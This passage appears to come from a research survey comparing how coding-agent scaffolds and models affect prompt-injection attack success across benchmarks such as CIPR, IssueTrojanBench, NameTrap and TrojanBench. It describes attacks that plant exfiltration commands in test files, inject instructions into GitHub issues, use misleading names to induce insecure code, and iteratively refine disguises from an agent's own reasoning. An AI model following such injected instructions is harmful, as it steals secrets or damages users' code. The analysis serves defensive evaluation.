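An interaction can also come from the choice of scale. Suppose a stricter scaffold lowers a weaker model's attack success rate from 50% to 20% and a stronger model's from 20% to 5.9%. In percentage points, the drop is about twice as large for the weaker model, 30 points against 14. But the odds, the ratio of successes to failures, fall fourfold for both models, from 1 to 0.25 for the weaker and from 0.25 to 0.0625 for the stronger. An analyst who works with the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, will therefore find no interaction.

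Percentage points are better for estimating how many incidents a company should expect, while log-odds are better for testing whether a scaffold affects different models in the same way, especially when some rates are close to 0% or 100% and have little room to fall or rise.

Converting percentages to log-odds can't remove a reversal, because log-odds rise whenever the percentage rises. In log-odds, the shares for the four Kimi cells are 16% model, 4% scaffold and 80% interaction, almost the same as before, and the six-model shares for OpenClaw and Claude Code hardly change either. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a study of general assistant tasks, reports a similar reversal in capability scores. In one analysis, a scaffold multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 for the reference model and by about 0.43 for Haiku, Anthropic's small model.

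### Chance variation that looks like an interaction

An agent that attempts the same tasks twice will usually get two different scores. If each configuration runs only once, the formula attributes this random variation to the model, the scaffold and their interaction, with much of it assigned to the interaction. For example, if six models each ran once on two scaffolds and the scores varied only by chance, the interaction's share would still average 45%. With two models and two scaffolds, it would average a third.

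Calculating the model's and scaffold's shares of the variation in pass rates gives percentages even when the pass rates differ little. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks, once each. The six pass rates ranged from 38% to 50%. By this calculation, the model accounts for 54% of the variation, the scaffold for 34% and their interaction for 12%. But the largest gap between two scaffolds with the same model was 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18, so these shares could be mostly noise.

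The Kimi reversal is far too large to be explained by chance in which tasks succeed. With about 1,000 tasks per cell, that should move a rate by only a point or two. But AgentHazard's results also have some other instability. Feng and colleagues report Qwen2.5-Coder in Claude Code at 57.8% in the main results and at 43.0% in a separate analysis of how harm builds up over a task. If every cell were that unstable, noise would account for roughly a third of the interaction in the six-model, two-scaffold grid.

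Repeating the runs makes it possible to estimate the noise. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five scaffolds, including Codex, Claude Code and OpenClaw, three times each on medical tasks. They add a term to the formula for run $r$:

$$y(m,s,r) = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_s + \gamma_{ms} + \varepsilon_{msr}$$

Averaged over four kinds of task, the shares were 58% for the model, 12% for the scaffold, 12% for their interaction and 18% for variation between reruns.

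That interaction share is probably still too high, because averaging three runs reduces the noise without removing it. The interaction has (5 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 16 degrees of freedom and the reruns have 25 × (3 − 1) = 50, so noise should add about 16/50 of the rerun share to the interaction, or 6 of its 12 percentage points. On the planning tasks, where reruns made up 40% of the variation, noise should account for nearly all of the 14% interaction share. Reruns make it possible to estimate and subtract this noise, as well as making the averages steadier.

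### The case that scaffolds matter more than models

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues argued that changing the scaffold often moves scores on long tasks at least as much as switching between leading models of similar ability. They reason that the scaffold controls the model's memory and how it recovers from errors, and that the effects accumulate over a long run.

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in Scale AI's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point gain was about twice the spread among the six leading models in the standard scaffold. On a smaller coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another.

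The scaffolds behind these public scores differ in many uncontrolled ways, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a crossed experiment. They ran each configuration twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is related to SWE-bench Pro but easier. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
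| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

By the sums of squares, the model accounts for 3% of the variation, the scaffold for 88% and their interaction for 9%. This split partly reflects which models and scaffolds were tested. The experimenters picked the three models because their scores on a coding leaderboard were almost equal. The full scaffold had context compression, retries after failed tool calls, self-checks and the ability to roll back to an earlier state, all of which the minimal scaffold lacked. Zhang and colleagues count six cases in which two models swap places when the scaffold changes, but three of these depend on a half-point lead, which is one solved task in 200 attempts.

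They also define scaffold variance in two different ways. In the statement of the thesis, it is the variance of one model's scores across scaffolds, which they later average over the models. In the decomposition that follows, it is the variance of the scaffold averages. With $N$ cells, the two quantities are

$$\frac{SS_S + SS_{MS}}{N} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{SS_S}{N}$$

The same ambiguity affects model variance. If both terms include the interaction, the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance in Wang and colleagues' grid is 18.48 to 2.37, or 7.8, the figure they publish. If neither does, it is 16.67 to 0.56, or about 30. The choice doesn't change which variance is larger, because they prove that the two ratios always fall on the same side of 1.

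The confusion matters more when deciding what would refute the thesis. After the decomposition, Zhang and colleagues restate the thesis as the claim that the scaffold and the interaction *together* outweigh the model, which credits the whole interaction to the scaffold. They then say the thesis would be wrong if average model variance exceeded average scaffold variance. AgentHazard's four Kimi cells satisfy both the restated thesis and the condition for refuting it. Scaffold and interaction together make up 85% of the variation, yet average model variance is 416 and average scaffold variance is 370. A large interaction is evidence that neither the model nor the scaffold has a fixed effect of its own, so it shouldn't be credited to either.

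In other crossed experiments on capability, the scaffold mattered less. In the medical tasks, the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance was between 0.18 and 0.64 for the full set of models. Liu and Han compared scaffold changes with plain reruns on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same configuration, while changing the model altered 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code, where it solved 36 or 37 of the tasks, than in mini-SWE-agent, where it solved 37, or OpenCode, where it solved 38.

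They did find that a scaffold's effect depended on the model. On a larger set of tasks, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently in part because it doesn't ask a model to continue when a response hits the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. Liu and Han used working products as shipped, whereas Zhang and colleagues included a deliberately bare scaffold. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. The smaller estimate seems the better guide for someone choosing among established products.

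### Why capability results don't settle the question for safety

The thesis concerns models of similar ability, but models that code equally well may not be equally prone to cause harm. If their safety training differs a lot, the model could affect safety results more than the scaffold does, even where the scaffold has the larger effect on coding results. The thesis also excludes short tasks. A scaffold can help an agent at every step of a long coding task, but an attack may need only one bad command to succeed.

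Some of the most important safety controls barely affect coding scores. A sandbox that blocks password theft can sharply cut the attack success rate without changing the number of solved tasks. A scaffold that improves coding could also make attacks more successful, since retries and better error messages help an agent finish harmful work too. The scaffold could therefore account for a larger or smaller share of a difference in safety than of a difference in capability, and the same component may improve one while worsening the other.

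Direct measurements are more useful, though their averages can also mislead. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found a negligible average scaffold effect across 60,112 safety outcomes, but one DeepSeek model's result on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed by as much as 47.5 points depending on the scaffold. TruthfulQA involves no attacker, so tests that run each model in each scaffold on poisoned repositories come closer to the risk a coding agent's user faces.

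## What happens when the model stays the same and the scaffold changes?

*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) was an early large test of coding products under attack. It compared the editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot, using models that included Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its test software, AIShellJack, hid 314 malicious instructions in rule files, which developers often download from the internet. Both editors could run commands without asking the user. The attacks succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time. That range combines the effects of changing the editor and changing the model, and both models are now more than a year old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

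Three benchmarks from 2026 kept a model fixed across scaffolds, and their results differ sharply. Attacks hidden in a project's tests succeeded more than three times as often against GPT-5.4 in Codex as in OpenCode. Attacks written into bug reports apparently succeeded equally often against GPT-5.4 in Codex's desktop app and in Cursor. The third benchmark measured whether agents could be led to write insecure code, and one of the six scaffolds did far worse than the rest.

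### Poisoned repositories in Codex and OpenCode

CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), a benchmark Zhu and colleagues published in August 2026, uses 20 real GitHub projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. The agent has to install and build the project, run its tests, fix a reported bug or add a requested feature. The attacker has planted a command that reads the computer's list of user accounts and sends it to a server. For the installation task the command is in a configuration file, and for the other three it is in a test file. In half the runs, the planted line instead starts a helper script deeper in the project, which contains the command.

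The agents could act without approval, and an attack succeeded only if the stolen file reached the researchers' dummy server. Each task had one plain wording and three that imitated the vague, terse or badly typed requests Zhu and colleagues found in screenshots on social media. With twenty projects, two hiding places and four wordings, each configuration had 160 planned runs per task.

The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 over all four wordings, with no added skills or rules.

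| Task | ASR in Codex | ASR in OpenCode | Alert rate in Codex | Alert rate in OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install and build | 29.6% | 12.2% | 30.9% | 21.8% |
| Run the tests | 44.7% | 13.1% | 8.2% | 2.5% |
| Fix a bug | 4.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Add a feature | 11.9% | 5.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The ASR was higher in Codex on every task. The gap was 32 points for running tests, 17 for installation and 7 or less for the two tasks that involved changing code.

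With the plain wording alone, the ASR for running tests was 51.3% in Codex and 11.8% in OpenCode. The other three wordings gave smaller gaps, of 22 to 30 points. The gap of almost 40 points for the plain wording is based on few runs. The percentages fit 20 successes in 39 Codex runs and 4 in 34 OpenCode runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly 18 to 56 points if the runs are independent. Another table in the paper implies 40 OpenCode runs for this wording, which would lower the OpenCode rate to 10.0%.

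For installation with the plain wording, the rates were 31.0% and 17.1%. Chance could explain that gap, but it is a much less plausible explanation for the gap across all four wordings. The runs reuse the same 20 projects, so they are not fully independent, and the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than a simple calculation would give.

Changing the model inside Codex made much less difference. GPT-5.5 had an overall ASR of 23.0%, against 22.6% for GPT-5.4. These are neighbouring models from one company, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much switching to another company's model would matter.

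### What could explain the Codex gap

Zhu and colleagues explain why the task matters with an example from axios, a popular JavaScript library. When asked to set up the project, the agent noticed a suspicious installation command and warned the user before running it. When asked to run the tests, it treated the poisoned file as an ordinary part of the tests and ran it. An agent checks configuration files, but it expects to execute test files.

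They don't explain the gap between scaffolds in the same way. They attribute it to differences between "agent implementations", without naming a part that might be responsible. The two products differ in many parts that could matter:

- Their standing instructions may differ in how hard they push the model to keep working until every test passes.
- Their tools may show the model different amounts of a file or of a command's output.
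- They may request different amounts of reasoning from the model.
- They have different rules for shortening a long history and for ending a run. Liu and Han found, for example, that OpenCode doesn't ask a model to continue when a response hits the length limit.

GPT-5.4 produced fewer warnings in OpenCode on every task, which suggests that OpenCode did not make it more suspicious. A better guess is that the runs in OpenCode reached the planted command less often, perhaps because they ended sooner. The model may also have avoided suspicious files in OpenCode without mentioning them. Comparing how often the model opened the poisoned file in each scaffold, and how often the file then ran, would help separate these explanations.

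The task results weakly support the explanation that OpenCode did less work. GPT-5.4 completed 36.8% of tasks in Codex and 20.6% in OpenCode. When the testers added ordinary skill files, however, OpenCode's completion rate rose to 32.3% while its ASR fell to 4.7%. If doing less work were the whole explanation, the ASR should have risen with the completion rate. But the run with skills used only half the benchmark, and Zhu and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with the full set.

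The completion rates are also in doubt, because a separate table gives Codex a different rate, 64.3%, for what appear to be the same runs, with the same ASR and alert rate. Until someone explains the discrepancy, correcting for the amount of work done wouldn't be very reliable.

The command-line version of Codex blocks network access by default, according to *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026), a blog article about Codex's defences. This is one of the best-known differences between the products, but it probably did not affect the results. The stolen file reached the attacker's server in 145 of the 641 Codex runs, so the test set-up must have left the block off or allowed a way around it. If the block had worked, the theft would probably have failed, and Codex might have had a lower ASR than OpenCode.

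That doesn't make the test unfair. Installing a project usually requires downloading packages, so many users will have allowed at least some network access. But the gap between Codex and OpenCode applies to agents with very broad permissions, so it can't be used to rank the two products at their default settings.

### Malicious issues in three products

In CIPR, the user's request is honest and the attack is somewhere in the project. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, July 2026) instead puts the attack in GitHub issues, the bug reports and feature requests that users ask agents to handle. According to Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, Singh and colleagues produced 696 malicious variants of six genuine issues from two Python projects. They ran each variant on six configurations, and the agent carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of the 4,176 runs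 (66.5%).

The variants had four aims, and the success rates differed widely:

| What the issue tried to make the agent do | ASR |
|---|---|
| Install a malicious package | 96.6% |
| Weaken the agent's own security settings | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that runs later | 59.8% |
| Exhaust the computer with thousands of processes | 24.9% |

*IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* tested malicious text placed in the issue itself, a comment on it, a PDF, a website, a source code comment or the written description attached to an image. The attacks succeeded 72.2% of the time in every location except the image description, where they succeeded 16.7% of the time.

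Hyrax's *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells code review, gives average rates of 79.2% for Codex Desktop, 66.5% for Cursor and 41.1% for Claude Code. This looks like a ranking of scaffolds, but the three products ran different sets of models. The rates for individual configurations give a very different picture:

| Model | Codex Desktop | Cursor | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
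| GPT-5.3 Codex | 84.8% | 84.8% | not run |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.6% | 73.6% | not run |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | not run | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Average | 79.2% | 66.5% | 41.1% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 in Cursor is inferred. With 696 runs per configuration, the five other rates correspond to 2,264 successes. Subtracting these from the total of 2,776 leaves 512, the same number as for GPT-5.4 in Codex Desktop. Cursor's average falls between the other two averages because it ran all three models.

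*IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* instead lists 66.5% as the rate for Cursor with GPT-5.3 Codex, which would mean an 18-point difference between Cursor and Codex Desktop with the same model. The figure is almost certainly Cursor's average over its three models, listed for one of them by mistake.

In these results, changing the scaffold made no difference for any of the three models. Sonnet 4.6 had the same rate in Cursor as in Claude Code, so we have no reason to attribute Claude Code's good average to its scaffold.

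The agreement is suspiciously close, though. The two scaffolds had identical numbers of successes in all three comparisons (590, 512 and 286). If each run had some independent randomness, two sets of 696 runs would typically differ by ten or more successes, so three exact ties would be very unlikely.

The most innocent explanation for the exact ties is that outcomes hardly varied within a group of similar issues. The identical 72.2% rates for five hiding places support this, as does the finding that moving, translating or shrinking the malicious text made almost no difference. If so, the 696 variants contain far fewer than 696 independent tests, and a modest scaffold effect could have gone unnoticed. An error in combining the results could also produce exact ties. The evidence is good enough to doubt a large scaffold effect on these attacks, but not to conclude that the effect is zero.

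### Who gets credit for a refusal?

Singh and colleagues also examined the 1,400 runs in which the attack failed, and attributed the rejections almost entirely to the models rather than the scaffolds. Hyrax reports that in 82.9% of these runs the model explicitly identified the instruction as malicious and refused it. In the other 17.1%, the agent rejected the text because of where it came from, such as an image description.

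It isn't clear whether the model or the scaffold should be credited for the second group, which contains about 240 runs. Hyrax counts them as blocked by the agent framework, but adds that the framework blocked them only because the model had already classified the source as having little authority. If they are credited to the model instead, the scaffolds rejected nothing.

A deeper problem for both groups is that this kind of attribution records where a refusal appears, which may not be where it was caused. For example, one scaffold's standing instructions might say that strangers write GitHub issues and that the agent shouldn't install packages they recommend. A model might then refuse the malicious package in that scaffold but install it in another. The record of the first run would show the model recognising the danger and refusing, so the refusal would be credited to the model even though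 the scaffold made the difference.

The scaffold also determines whether the model receives an image description, and whether that description is labeled as part of an image or mixed with the rest of the issue. If the label leads the model to ignore the text, the scaffold is partly responsible for that result. A scaffold that drops the description altogether would prevent the attack without any visible refusal.

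To find out whether a scaffold influenced a refusal, a tester has to put the same model in a different scaffold and see whether it still refuses. The matching rates for Cursor and the other two products therefore support Singh and colleagues' conclusion better than their analysis of the refusals does. But even perfect agreement would show only that the scaffolds had equal effects. If the scaffolds contained equally useful warnings, their rates would match, even though each might be much better than the rate for a scaffold with no warnings.

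Singh and colleagues did test one way a scaffold might influence the model, by putting markers around untrusted text. Hyrax reports that the markers failed to stop the attacks. This makes it less likely that small differences in labelling or wording had a large effect, although a more forceful instruction might still work.

The result also provides little evidence about controls that block an action after the model has proposed it. The study tested Codex Desktop, not the command-line version, which blocks network access by default, so an attempt to download a malicious package would fail. The block would be most useful against the attack that succeeded 96.6% of the time. It would be less useful against a change to the agent's security settings if those settings are in the project folder, where the agent can write. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* expects a much lower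 attack success rate for a properly configured command-line version, but acknowledges that no independent benchmark has checked this.

The claim that scaffolds contributed almost nothing is plausible for these products as tested, but it doesn't apply to scaffolds with such controls turned on.

### Misleading names in six scaffolds

*NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that gets an agent to write a security hole into a developer's program without the agent running anything malicious. The attacker publishes a Python file whose variable and function names suggest an insecure way of doing something. For example, the names might imply that a command is already trusted and needs no checking. When a developer asks an agent to complete the file, the agent follows the hint and writes the insecure code.

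To build the bait, Chang and colleagues took files from popular GitHub projects and removed lines that security scanners had flagged, leaving gaps for an agent to fill. An attacker's agent then renamed things in the file without changing its behaviour. After each round of renaming, a fresh agent filled the gaps and the scanners checked the result. The first version that produced the intended weakness became the bait, if further checks confirmed that only names had changed. The attacker stopped after ten rounds if nothing worked.

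Six scaffolds received the bait, all running the same model, a compressed version of Qwen-3.5-27B. The attack succeeded if a scanner found the intended weakness in the finished code. That weakness was one of four: letting outside input run as a system command, letting it run as a script in a web page, using weak cryptography, or loading saved data in a way that can execute hidden code.

| Scaffold | System command | Web script | Weak cryptography | Unsafe loading | Overall |
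|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 100.0% | 63.3% | 60.0% | 27.5% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode | 32.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 24.0% | 30.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 30.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Code | 11.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 55.0% | 25.0% |
| Codex | 15.7% | 30.0% | 0.0% | 42.0% | 23.8% |
| OpenHands | 33.3% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

The overall rates range from 22.5% to 56.0%, and Aider accounts for most of the spread. The other five scaffolds are within about 8 points of one another overall, but they differ widely on individual weaknesses. For example, Codex never produced the weak cryptography, while Claude Code produced it 70% of the time.

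These differences may not all come from the scaffolds, because the six agents may have worked on different files. Chang and colleagues first had each agent complete each original file ten times. They kept a file for that agent only if none of the ten attempts contained the intended weakness and the agent had edited the file at least once.

The overall rates depend on how many files of each type an agent kept. If the four weaknesses counted equally, Claude Code's rate would be 34.2% instead of 25.0% and Codex's would be 21.9%, putting the two products about 12 points apart, although their overall rates are almost the same. Aider is the worst on both measures, at 56.0% overall and 62.7% with equal weights.

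Passing the initial check also doesn't prove that an agent would never introduce the weakness into a clean file. If an agent introduces it 5% of the time, the file still has a 60% chance of passing all ten attempts, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Requiring only one edit weakens the check further, because an attempt that leaves the file unchanged can't introduce the weakness.

A control experiment shows why this matters. When Chang and colleagues renamed things at random, the agents still produced the intended weaknesses, from 5.6% of the time in mini-SWE-agent to 20.0% in Aider. Some of this may be the effect of confusing names, and some may be the agents' normal rate of mistakes. Subtracting the random-renaming rate gives a rough estimate of what the attacker's choice of names added:

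| Scaffold | Attacker's names | Random names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 56.0% | 20.0% | 36.0 points |
| mini-SWE-agent | 26.7% | 5.6% | 21.1 points |
| Codex | 24.7% | 7.1% | 17.6 points |
| Claude Code | 25.0% | 10.0% | 15.0 points |
| OpenCode | 30.8% | 17.7% | 13.1 points |
| OpenHands | 23.4% | 10.4% | 13.0 points |

The rates for Codex and OpenHands are slightly higher here because they exclude code that the scanners couldn't parse. OpenCode had the second-highest success rate, but by this measure it is close to the lowest. The total matters to a developer worried about insecure code, whatever its cause, while the difference matters more to someone studying the attack.

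Aider's result is large enough that a real scaffold effect seems likely, though a different selection of files could have exaggerated it. Sandboxes and approval prompts probably don't explain the effect, since the harm is in the user's own code. The more likely causes are what each scaffold shows the model and how it has the model edit and check its work. The comparison can't separate these causes, since the products differ in all of them at once.

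### How large is the scaffold effect?

The best estimate of the difference between Codex and OpenCode with GPT-5.4 is about 32 points for poisoned tests and about 17 for poisoned installation files. It is reasonable to attribute most of this to the scaffold, because the model, projects, planted commands and wordings were the same, and the gap is too large to be chance. If one scaffold set the model to reason for longer, that would also be part of the scaffold's effect, unless the testers had chosen the setting.

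For malicious issues, the best estimate of the scaffold's effect is close to zero, subject to the reservations about those exact ties. For misleading names, five of the scaffolds differ from one another by less than 10 points, while Aider differs from each of the others by more than 25. The causal claim is weaker here than in CIPR because the agents may not have received the same files.

The pattern may exist because a scaffold matters more when the attack depends on how the agent works through a project. In CIPR, the planted command does nothing unless the agent runs the right file, and the scaffold can affect how far the agent gets. A malicious issue is part of the assignment, so in any scaffold the model will usually see it and have to decide whether to comply.

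This is only a guess, and NameTrap's results don't fit it well, because Aider did much worse than the other scaffolds even though the agent has to work on the poisoned file in all of them. The benchmarks also compared different pairs of products. OpenCode wasn't in IssueTrojanBench and Cursor wasn't in CIPR, so Codex and Cursor might also have similar rates on poisoned tests. Running all of these products on both kinds of attack would settle that. It would take a crossed study to find out whether the CIPR gap also appears with models other than GPT-5.4.

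None of the three comparisons shows which part of the scaffold caused the difference. For CIPR, a good first step would be to check how often the planted file ran in each scaffold. If it ran equally often, the explanation that OpenCode did less would be wrong. The next step would be to give OpenCode the standing instructions from Codex, then swap the tools and the rules for ending a run, one at a time.

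Nobody has identified the source of the advantage, so Codex's developers can't copy it and OpenCode's developers could lose it by accident. If OpenCode's low attack success rate is a side effect of runs ending early, an update that helps the agent finish more work could raise that rate without weakening any security feature.

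## When both are varied, which matters more?

Scaffold effects of 17 to 32 points, like those between Codex and OpenCode, are hard to judge without knowing how much changing the model would have changed the same rates. Some tests isolate the model's effect by running several models in one small scaffold. Two larger studies vary both the model and the scaffold, and they reach different conclusions.

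### Several models in one small scaffold

*CodeIPI*, part of Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests hosted by the UK government, gives an agent 45 bugs to fix. In 35 of the tasks, the bug report, a code comment, the README or a settings file contains an injected instruction. The scaffold is a plain loop with a shell tool and a Python tool, and its prompt warns the model about injections. The container has no network access, so the scorer counts an attempted theft as a success for the attacker.

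| Model | Injections resisted | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.1% | 91.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.6% | 100% |

GPT-4.1 resisted 34 injections and Sonnet 4.6 resisted 31, too small a gap to rank them. GPT-4o mini did as well as GPT-4o but finished fewer than half its tasks, so it may have resisted some injections only because it failed to make progress. The resistance rates may also be too high, because the maintainers corrected the scorer five days after updating these results. The correction made it look for stolen secrets in the output of the agent's commands, and 15 of the 35 attacks are attempts to steal something.

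The offline replay in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* used newer models: Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. Each responded once to each of 43 attacks, with the same short prompts and four imitation tools. The small, fast model that followed some of the attacks was Luna. It followed eight, seven of which targeted an agent that sorts new issues. Luna followed four of the eight attacks that tried to forge an agent's verdict, for example by getting it to apply a label the attacker wanted, but only four of the 19 that tried to steal secrets.

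The prompts and tools were the same for every model, so the difference between Luna and the rest must come from the models, and eight against zero is unlikely to be luck. But a model that follows none of 43 attacks could still have a true rate of about 7%. The effective sample is also smaller than 43, because one account posted 11 of the attacks as copies of the same bait.

Neither test measures an actual product. CodeIPI's two-tool loop lacks the prompts and permission checks of Claude Code or Codex. Nothing ran in the GitHub replay, so attacks that needed several steps were scored on their first step alone. A scaffold could also easily have changed the replay's ranking. When the experimenters removed hidden comments from the text before the model read it, Luna followed no attacks. A scaffold can do that filtering, and here it worked as well as switching to a better model. But it would also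 remove projects' messages to their own agents, which made up two-thirds of the hidden text for AI agents that the study found in issues, pull requests and comments.

### How TrojanForge builds its attacks

Yang and colleagues varied the model and the scaffold together. Their benchmark, TrojanBench, has 384 poisoned repositories, which they produced with an automated attacker called TrojanForge. How TrojanForge works affects what the results mean.

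TrojanForge first runs the target agent on a clean repository with an ordinary task, such as fixing a reported bug, to find which pieces of code the agent's commands execute. Next, it tells a reviewer running the same model as the target that the repository contains malicious code, and has the reviewer rank those pieces from most to least suspicious. The attacker picks from the three least suspicious places, writes four disguises and tries each one on the target. If the agent catches all four, TrojanForge reads the agent's reasoning, turns each reason for suspicion into a rule for the next round, and writes four more. It gives up after three rounds. It saves disguises that work in a library for use on later repositories.

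The planted code emails secrets to the attacker, deletes files, replaces keys or server addresses with the attacker's own, or adds a back door such as a hidden administrator account. In one repository, TrojanForge built a chain of 1,000 nearly identical layers of code and put the theft in layer 723. In another, it added a fake audit log recording that someone had already approved the malicious module.

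This direct attack produced the overall rates of 64.7% for Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and 75.0% for DeepSeek's scaffold with V4-Flash. Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna (73.1%) and OpenClaw with GLM-5.2 (73.8%) came in between. But each attempt allowed up to 12 disguises, so a more resistant agent could delay the attacker without lowering the final rate much. The attack took about 12 trials per success against Claude Code and about nine against DeepSeek's scaffold. Each product also faced its own set of 34 repositories, so the ten-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference between them.

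### Sixteen configurations against the same attacks

The replays are a better comparison. Yang and colleagues ran the successful repositories, unchanged, on all four models in all four scaffolds. They also tried two more models from the same family in each scaffold, for 12 models in total.

The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four kinds of damage. Each row leaves out the repositories that TrojanForge built against that row's model, so the set of attacks is the same within a row but differs slightly between rows. The figure for Opus 4.8 in DeepSeek's scaffold is inferred from that scaffold's overall average.

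| Model | DeepSeek | Codex | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.6% | 64.7% | 57.1% | 62.3% |
| V4-Flash | 53.6% | 60.8% | 51.7% | 58.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.9% | 54.8% | 54.7% | 55.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 28% | 27.6% | 29.1% | 29.4% |

Yang and colleagues found that changing the scaffold moved a model's average by at most 9.1 points, and by less than 3 for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8. To compare models, they instead matched the attacks within each scaffold, and the best and worst models differed by 22 to 31 points. They conclude that model safety matters more than scaffold safety, and that developers should choose a model for its safety before choosing an agent for its tools.

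The way attacks transfer between products also indicates that the resistance to theft attacks comes from Opus 4.8 and stays with it across scaffolds. Theft attacks built against Claude Code succeeded 78.6% of the time on the other three default products, while those built against the other products succeeded only 32.3% of the time on Claude Code. When Opus 4.8 ran in other scaffolds instead, attacks built elsewhere did no better, succeeding 22% of the time in Codex and 30% in OpenClaw. When the other three models ran in Claude Code, such attacks succeeded between 44% and 68% of the time, even excluding those built against the model being tested.

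Transfer also depends on the kind of damage. Theft carried over to new configurations 59% of the time and deletion 63%, compared with 44% for tampering and 36% for back doors. Yang and colleagues suggest that tampering and back doors depend more on how a particular agent reads and edits the code. Some attacks also worked on two commercial agents that TrojanForge had never targeted. Of 20 successful repositories tried on both, 90% worked on WorkBuddy and 75% on Dumate.

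### Does model safety outweigh scaffold safety?

Most of the 22 to 31 point difference between models comes from the gap between Opus 4.8 and the other three. Those three differ by about 4 to 14 points within a scaffold, which is not far from the 2 to 9 point difference from changing the scaffold. With only those three models, the study would have found the effects of model and scaffold roughly comparable.

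The extra models partly support the conclusion, because they show that big differences between models aren't limited to Opus. In OpenClaw, GLM-5.3 had about half the rate of GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3-Flash was in between, at 41.9%. In DeepSeek's scaffold, V4-Pro averaged 61.4% and an experimental vision version of V4-Flash averaged about 32%. But these may not all be differences in safety. The replays don't record whether the agent finished its task, and an experimental model might avoid running malicious code simply by getting less done.

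A model's resistance to one kind of attack may also not predict its resistance to another. GPT-5.6 Terra followed none of the injected instructions from GitHub, while Luna followed 19%, but they were almost level against the poisoned repositories in Codex, at about 64% and 65%.

TrojanForge's design limits what the replays can show about scaffolds. The benchmark includes only repositories whose attacks have already succeeded against some agent, and the malicious code lies on the path of the normal task. When Yang and colleagues traced a sample of the successful attacks, they found that the agent had reached the planted code in the course of its work every time. A scaffold can affect how far an agent gets through a project, which is one possible reason for the gap between Codex and OpenCode in CIPR, but that effect has little chance to change these results. They depend mostly on whether the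 model notices something odd in the code it reads, which is very likely determined more by the choice of model than by the scaffold.

The averages also leave out the cases where a change of scaffold coincides with the largest drops. The 98 repositories built against Luna in Codex all succeeded there, by construction. With Luna in other scaffolds, they succeeded 43.9% of the time in OpenClaw, 34.7% in DeepSeek's scaffold and 25.5% in Claude Code. Excluding these cases is reasonable, since TrojanForge kept each repository after a single success, and some would presumably fail on a second try in Codex too. Without reruns, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the scaffold and how much from chance. This problem doesn't affect the 18-point gap between OpenClaw and Claude Code, because neither was the original target. That gap is twice the largest scaffold effect in the published averages.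 The comparable gaps for V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, on the repositories built against them, were 8 points or less.

The choice of scaffold may also affect different models in opposite ways. On theft attacks, V4-Flash did better in Claude Code than in Codex, at 54% against 69%, while Opus 4.8 did worse, at 33% against 23%. Each rate covers only 48 or 60 repositories, so neither gap is reliable on its own. But the gaps are a reason to distrust an average effect near zero, since opposite effects can cancel out.

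Yang and colleagues capped every run at 80 turns and put all four scaffolds under "the same tool protocol", but they don't state the approval or sandbox settings. Agents on every scaffold, including Codex, sent stolen secrets out by email, so outgoing connections must have been possible. If the shared protocol replaced each product's own tools, it also removed one of the main ways in which the scaffolds differ, and the study's design would partly account for a small scaffold effect.

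For this reason, their advice that vendors should invest in model-level defences "rather than harness-side guardrails alone" goes further than the evidence. Nobody compared the scaffolds with their guardrails on and off. A network limit, for example, would have stopped the emails whichever model was running. There is good evidence for the narrower conclusion that when malicious code was already on the task's path and the agent was free to run it, choosing Opus 4.8 over the other three models helped more than any choice among these scaffolds.

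### Poisoned skills in native scaffolds and in OpenCode

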